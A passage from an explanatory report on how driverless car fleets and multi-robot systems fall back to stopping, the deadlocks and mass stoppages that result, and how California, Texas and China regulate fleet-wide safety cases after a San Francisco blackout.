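or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time, after which it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The formula compares the two cars' stopping distances in the worst case that these assumptions allow.

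If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 metres per second squared, b at 5 and B at 8, the safe distance is about 19 metres. A more cautious designer might assume that the front car could stop instantly, which removes the last term and increases the distance to about 33 metres. If the cars are 5 metres long, a lane at that speed can carry about 1,400 cars an hour instead of 2,200. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this conflict between caution and traffic flow, and argue that regulators should set the values.

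They prove that no cars will collide if all of them obey the rules. An accident can happen only after a distance has become unsafe, and the required response begins early enough to prevent it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem-proving program to check the part of the argument about cars in line. This is useful for fleets because a whole row of cars could brake together without hitting one another, but the rules don't protect them from a human driver who follows too closely.

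The proof covers only collisions, so a street full of permanently stationary cars would satisfy the theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted to avoid over-cautious driving that blocks traffic, such as a car changing lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the road stays passable.

The method of proof also tends to favour braking. Each car works out a separate response to every other car and obeys the strictest limit. This works because instructions to brake never contradict one another, whereas an instruction to speed up for the car behind might conflict with one to brake for the car in front. A car can therefore obey the rules without communicating with the others, but the rules alone don't guarantee that any car will move again.

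### Cautious robots that get stuck

Robotics researchers have studied such standstills in detail. In a common design, one controller steers each robot towards its goal, and a safety filter changes the command as little as possible to prevent a collision. The filter uses a *control barrier function*, written h, which is positive when two robots are far enough apart and zero at the limit. It requires

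dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, the robots may approach each other only more and more slowly, and at zero they may come no closer.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that two robots on a straight line, each with its goal on the far side of the other, always stop face to face. The smallest change to a command to go forward is to slow down, and nothing in the calculation favours turning left or right, so the filter reduces each robot's speed to zero while its goal is still ahead. This is a *deadlock*, in which each agent waits for a change that none of them will make.

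Grover and colleagues found that giving one robot a more aggressive controller did not help, so different software settings alone may not prevent a deadlock. In a test with three real robots, all three stopped short of their goals until a person intervened. The number of possible deadlocked arrangements also rose steeply as robots were added. They designed a controller that leads robots out of a deadlock without breaking the distance limit, and demonstrated it with two and three robots.

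Newer designs still have this problem. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports that every barrier-function method in its long multi-vehicle test led to deadlock. To free the vehicles, the researchers' software detected when two of them had kept similar headings for too long and made them turn away from each other for 100 time steps. The turn commands still went through the safety filter. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) gives robots without a central controller an indicator of when they need to resolve a deadlock.

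*A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that some methods only change robots' speed along fixed paths and can't guarantee that a large group will avoid deadlock. It mentions an earlier remedy that nudges every robot to its right. Because they all follow the same instruction, robots facing each other move to opposite sides and can pass if there is room. A car in a one-lane street doesn't have that room. However, right-of-way rules on roads often decide who goes first, so the laboratory results may overstate how often cars would get stuck.

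A central controller can prevent some deadlocks from forming. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) studied robots whose corridors cross. Their controller assigns each pair a preference about which robot should yield, without fixing the order in advance. If one robot has preference over all the others and every stationary robot's own controller would make it move, the robots can't all become stuck before any has cleared the crossing.

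The proof covers any number of robots, but the simulations used two, which started 30 metres from the crossing. Switching which robot had preference reversed the order in which they crossed. When the robot with preference failed and braked 10 metres from the centre, the other went first. When the robot with preference failed inside the crossing, the other stopped safely at the edge, but the crossing remained blocked. A proof that working robots will avoid deadlock therefore doesn't cover a robot whose fallback leaves it in the way.

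### When should one agent accept more risk?

Several of these methods add little risk for the individual agent. A random delay before reconnecting keeps it offline a little longer, and a limit on cars per street means some lost business. It is harder to decide whether an agent should carry on when stopping would be safer for it.

Let H(k) be the harm from k agents in fallback at once, and let r be the extra expected harm if one agent carries on in a reduced mode instead of stopping. A lone agent should stop if r is greater than H(1). If k agents face the same choice, they do less harm if they all carry on than if they all stop, as long as r is less than H(k)/k. For a jointly unsafe fallback, H(k)/k can be much larger than H(1). When r lies between the two values, an agent should stop if it alone has the problem, but the whole fleet should carry on if every agent has it.

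In the earlier example of a district that locks up, one stopped car causes five minutes of delay, while each of 800 stopped cars causes five hours. Each car in a group of 800 could therefore justify taking 60 times as much risk to carry on. This assumes that the cars' mistakes are independent. If all 800 misread the same junction in the same way, carrying on together could do far more harm than the sum of the separate risks.

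The cars also don't all have to make the same choice. In the example, the district locks only after 20 cars have stopped, so the best arrangement might let the 19 cars with the worst sensors stop while the others move slowly. Each operator would want its own cars among the 19, because when almost everyone else keeps moving, stopping one more car is safer for its owner and does little harm to anyone else. Someone would therefore have to decide which cars stop.

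The people who take the extra risk are often not the ones who benefit. When an inverter stays connected through a disturbance, its owner risks damage to the equipment so that other customers keep their power. When a robotaxi moves through a dark junction without confirmation, its passengers and nearby pedestrians face a higher risk of a crash, but the benefit may go to a patient in an ambulance several streets away. The operator may be liable for a crash but pay little for a delay, so it has a reason to prefer stopping. Regulators can change that incentive, but they then have to decide how much crash risk a pedestrian should bear to keep the road open for others.

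## What must an operator show before a fleet may rely on its fallback?

Regulators usually approve a driverless fleet by examining one car's driving system. California's rules, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles calls the most comprehensive in the United States, now also include some duties for the fleet as a whole. But an operator with a permit can still grow from 100 cars to 1,000 on the same streets without applying for an amended permit, even though the larger fleet could cause a jam that the smaller one could not.

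### California's permit

The California DMV adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026, four months after the San Francisco blackout (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Most of the drafting came before the blackout, since public comment began in April 2025 and only the last of three comment periods came afterward (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*).

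California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 governs regular service, and its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 governs testing and defines the terms for both. An operator first tests its cars with a safety driver and then without one. It also submits a description of its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" could cover a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi. But the DMV's definition of a minimal risk condition, which follows J3016, mentions only the risk of a crash.

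| Requirement for a driverless passenger car | What it covers | Numerical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing in each phase | The driving system | 50,000 miles |
| Describe how a car stops after a failure, leaving the active lanes where practicable | One car | None |
| Describe the backups for a lost data link | One car and its network | None |
| Answer emergency crews, by phone or through the car | The operator's staff | 30 seconds |
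| Tell cars to leave or avoid an emergency area | The fleet | Two minutes |
| Describe how the operator decides how many remote assistants it needs | The operator's staff | None |
| Report immobilised cars every quarter | Each car | No limit on their number |

The two-minute rule comes from a 2024 state law, AB 1777. According to Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation, emergency officials have been able to send an operator a message marking off an area since July 2026. The rule is the clearest duty on a whole fleet. It gives the operator two minutes to tell its cars to leave, but the regulations set no deadline for them to do so, and a car waiting at a junction for remote advice may be unable to obey. Because the same message triggers every car in the area, they may also all head for the same few exits.

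The 30-second rule covers only emergency crews, so an operator could answer every fire officer on time while hundreds of its cars waited for remote advice.

The reporting rule would also not have covered most of the 1,593 stops Waymo's cars made during the blackout. The DMV counts a car as immobilised if it stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Fewer than 64 of the stops could have met this definition, because after most of them the car eventually drove on by itself.

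An operator needs an amended permit for seven kinds of change, including new areas, new types of road and a top speed increase of more than 15 miles per hour, but not for adding cars. The regulations mention the expected fleet size only as an example of what the safety case may describe. Before driverless testing, a company must tell local authorities how many vehicles it will use, but the notice required before regular service lists the roads, dates and hours and not the number of cars.

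The DMV has stronger powers after something goes wrong. It can restrict how many cars operate in an area, when they run and which types of road they use. It can impose these limits immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which requires a substantial likelihood of causing or worsening a severe injury, so a jam that only delays people would not qualify.

AB 1777 also lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must report it to the DMV within 72 hours. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, expected these notices to help the DMV track safety and adjust permits (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2024). Critics cited by the trucking magazine Land Line objected that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. The new regulations partly address this by letting the DMV restrict or suspend a company's permit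 if it breaks the reporting rule. But each notice covers only one car, and a row of stopped cars may not have broken any traffic law that an officer would cite.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. Six days earlier, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May. Waymo said the latest ones caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

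The ban removed part of a fleet's service, but it did not leave cars standing in the road. An operator that receives such an order can let cars finish their trips and use other routes for later trips. In an unplanned stop, the cars stay where they are. The ban probably put more robotaxis on city streets, since trips that would have used the freeway now need another route.

The fault was also the opposite of the one in the blackout, because these cars kept driving where they should have stopped. If an operator can lose freeway access for entering a closure but faces no limit on stoppages, it has good reason to make its cars stop more readily.

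### Texas and China

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. These requirements go beyond testing one car, but a response plan is useful in a blackout only if it covers many cars stopping at once. EMS1's summary doesn't mention a limit on stoppages or a response time.

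When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China had only a draft of a mandatory national safety standard for driverless cars, and public comment on it closed 13 days later. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a law firm's summary based on a machine translation, says the draft requires the system to be able to change lanes and stop without obstructing traffic if the person in the driver's seat fails to take over. This is close to the minimum that Smith wanted for the minimal risk condition. But the draft is much briefer and more general about level 4 cars, which need nobody in that seat.

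The draft would limit remote staff's role in driving and require operators to monitor communications with the cars. Inspectors could examine a manufacturer's safety case, and the authorities approve each model before it goes on the road. Approving a model doesn't establish how many cars of that model can safely stop at once. Sidley describes most of the requirements as qualitative, with words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", and says the few numerical criteria apply largely to level 3. Sidley's summary includes no limit on stoppages, no deadline for remote staff and no plan for a mass stoppage.

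### Should larger fleets face further conditions?

California's other regulator, the CPUC, opened a proceeding on robotaxi services (R.25-08-013) in August 2025. After the blackout, it asked for an account of the stoppages and any wider safety issues it should consider. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the proceeding to address. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals, that it had already made improvements, and that it had a team of incident managers on duty at all hours, with more than 100 specialists available to support them.

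The CPUC also asked whether it should set a standard for how quickly customer support must reach a passenger. Waymo opposed one because staffing and response times may change as fleets grow and cars need less help. It saw no sign that customers had generally waited unreasonably long, and proposed that each operator describe its expected response times in a passenger safety plan.

An operator could meet a limit on waiting time with more staff, quicker answers or cars that need less help. The limit therefore avoids Waymo's reasonable concern about staffing, which is that a fixed ratio of staff to cars would soon be out of date. Customers' typical wait is a poor measure of readiness for an emergency, because thousands of ordinary days can hide one evening when the queue grows out of control.

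San Francisco officials want operators to respond faster and to stop relying on police and fire crews to move robotaxis. Smith writes that emergency crews in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. This reliance does the most harm in a disaster, when other emergencies must wait while a crew moves a robotaxi.

Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, engineers who study automated vehicle safety, want operators to meet further permit conditions as their fleets grow. This is reasonable because harm rises with the number of stopped cars, so a safe record with 20 cars is weak evidence that 800 would be safe.

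The main argument against such conditions is that they could delay a technology that prevents injuries. According to Sataua, Waymo claims 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. If that is right, keeping its cars off the road would mean more injuries. But the figures are the company's own, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions that its software has kept changing over those miles. The figures also cover crashes, so they are little help in judging the harm from a mass stoppage. Under a condition tied to fleet size, an operator could still expand if it showed that its support had grown too.

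Smith and the law professor Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers sudden changes in driving conditions, lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and recovery crews, roads blocked by automated vehicles, and public dependence on those vehicles. Smith wants local officials to take part because they often know the most about the problem but have the least power over it. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, made a similar recommendation in late 2024. These plans need to be tested in a simulated emergency before a real one happens.

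The parties also disagree about who may see the evidence. Waymo voluntarily released its count of stoppages, but says the same kind of data in its quarterly reports to the CPUC is confidential. It wants companies with at least three years of driverless service to report once a year instead of every quarter. It also warned that it might have to stop publishing its passenger safety plan if the CPUC required much more detail about its internal operations.

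### A safety case for the whole fleet

California already requires many of the documents that a fleet's safety case would need, but no argument that connects them. That argument could consist of five claims:

1. The operator has listed the triggers that its cars share.
2. It has set an upper limit on how many cars can be in fallback at once.
3. It has estimated the harm when that many cars stop, and the harm is acceptable.
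4. It has measured how quickly staff and recovery crews can end the stoppages when demand is at its highest.
5. It has tested all of this together in a drill.

Waymo's San Francisco fleet in a blackout can serve as an example.

A list of the triggers that a fleet's vehicles would share in a blackout would include dark traffic signals, failed phone masts, blocked streets and depots without power. Waymo has disclosed evidence for two of these, the surge in requests about dark signals and the loss of power at its own facilities. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, but Waymo could publish the triggers it knows about, much as grid planners are starting to collect the settings at which data centres disconnect.

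The cautious estimate of how many cars could fall back at once is every car in the affected area. Public evidence supports using that number for 20 December, when 829 cars spent time in the area, though perhaps not all at once. Waymo might justify a lower number now that it can mark a region as blacked out and so reduce the cars' requests. To check that, a regulator would need the rate of requests with and without the marking, which Waymo has not published. An operator could also cap the number of cars it sends into each district. The cap would limit how many cars fall back together even if nobody had listed the trigger, but the DMV would have to enforce it as the fleet grew.

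Estimating the harm requires the number of stops and the duration and position of each one. Waymo has published the number but withholds the rest. The city can report some of the consequences, such as the delayed ambulance. A regulator would also have to decide how much harm is acceptable, and California has set no figure.

**Rescue capacity.** The earlier formula for a queue of cars waiting for remote help can be turned round to give the number of helpers needed, c, for a chosen average wait:

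c = (N × S)/(W + S + T)

Here N is the number of cars, S the time a helper spends on each request, W the average wait and T the driving time between requests. Suppose 829 cars each ask for help after five minutes of driving, and the average wait should be no more than two minutes. If each request takes a helper one minute, the operator needs 104 helpers. If it takes ten seconds, 20 are enough. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide, which could be far too few or ample, depending on how long each request took during the blackout. Waymo has not released that figure. Twice as many cars in fallback need twice as many helpers, which is a good reason to link permit conditions to fleet size.

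Besides remote advice, a rescue depends on the emergency hotline and recovery crews. Public evidence shows that the hotline failed under load in December 2025, when a city dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Operators must now certify that they answer within 30 seconds, but a measurement taken during a surge would be stronger evidence. Waymo has not published how many cars its recovery crews can move in an hour.

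An operator could test most of the system in a drill that doesn't block any streets. It could send its remote staff hundreds of simulated requests at once while city dispatchers call the hotline and other staff look after the real cars. Late at night, it could order a few dozen cars to leave a district and count how many reach a parking space, then repeat the test with the main data link switched off. If the operator had predicted a two-minute wait for a response and the drill produced a ten-minute wait, it would have to revise the safety case or reduce the fleet. The drill can't reproduce crowded streets, so the operator would still need a traffic simulation to estimate the harm from a fleet-wide fallback.

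California requires operators to describe how they test their incident plans, such as through simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an imagined emergency, which can expose confusion about who is in charge but doesn't measure a queue. Waymo's filing to the CPUC describes its planning and incident team but doesn't report a drill, so public evidence does not support the fifth claim.

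Waymo could complete the case without publishing all the missing data. The DMV can consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, and those experts could check staffing levels and stop durations in confidence. The city would still need the results of the drill, because its dispatchers have to plan for the cars the operator can't move in time.
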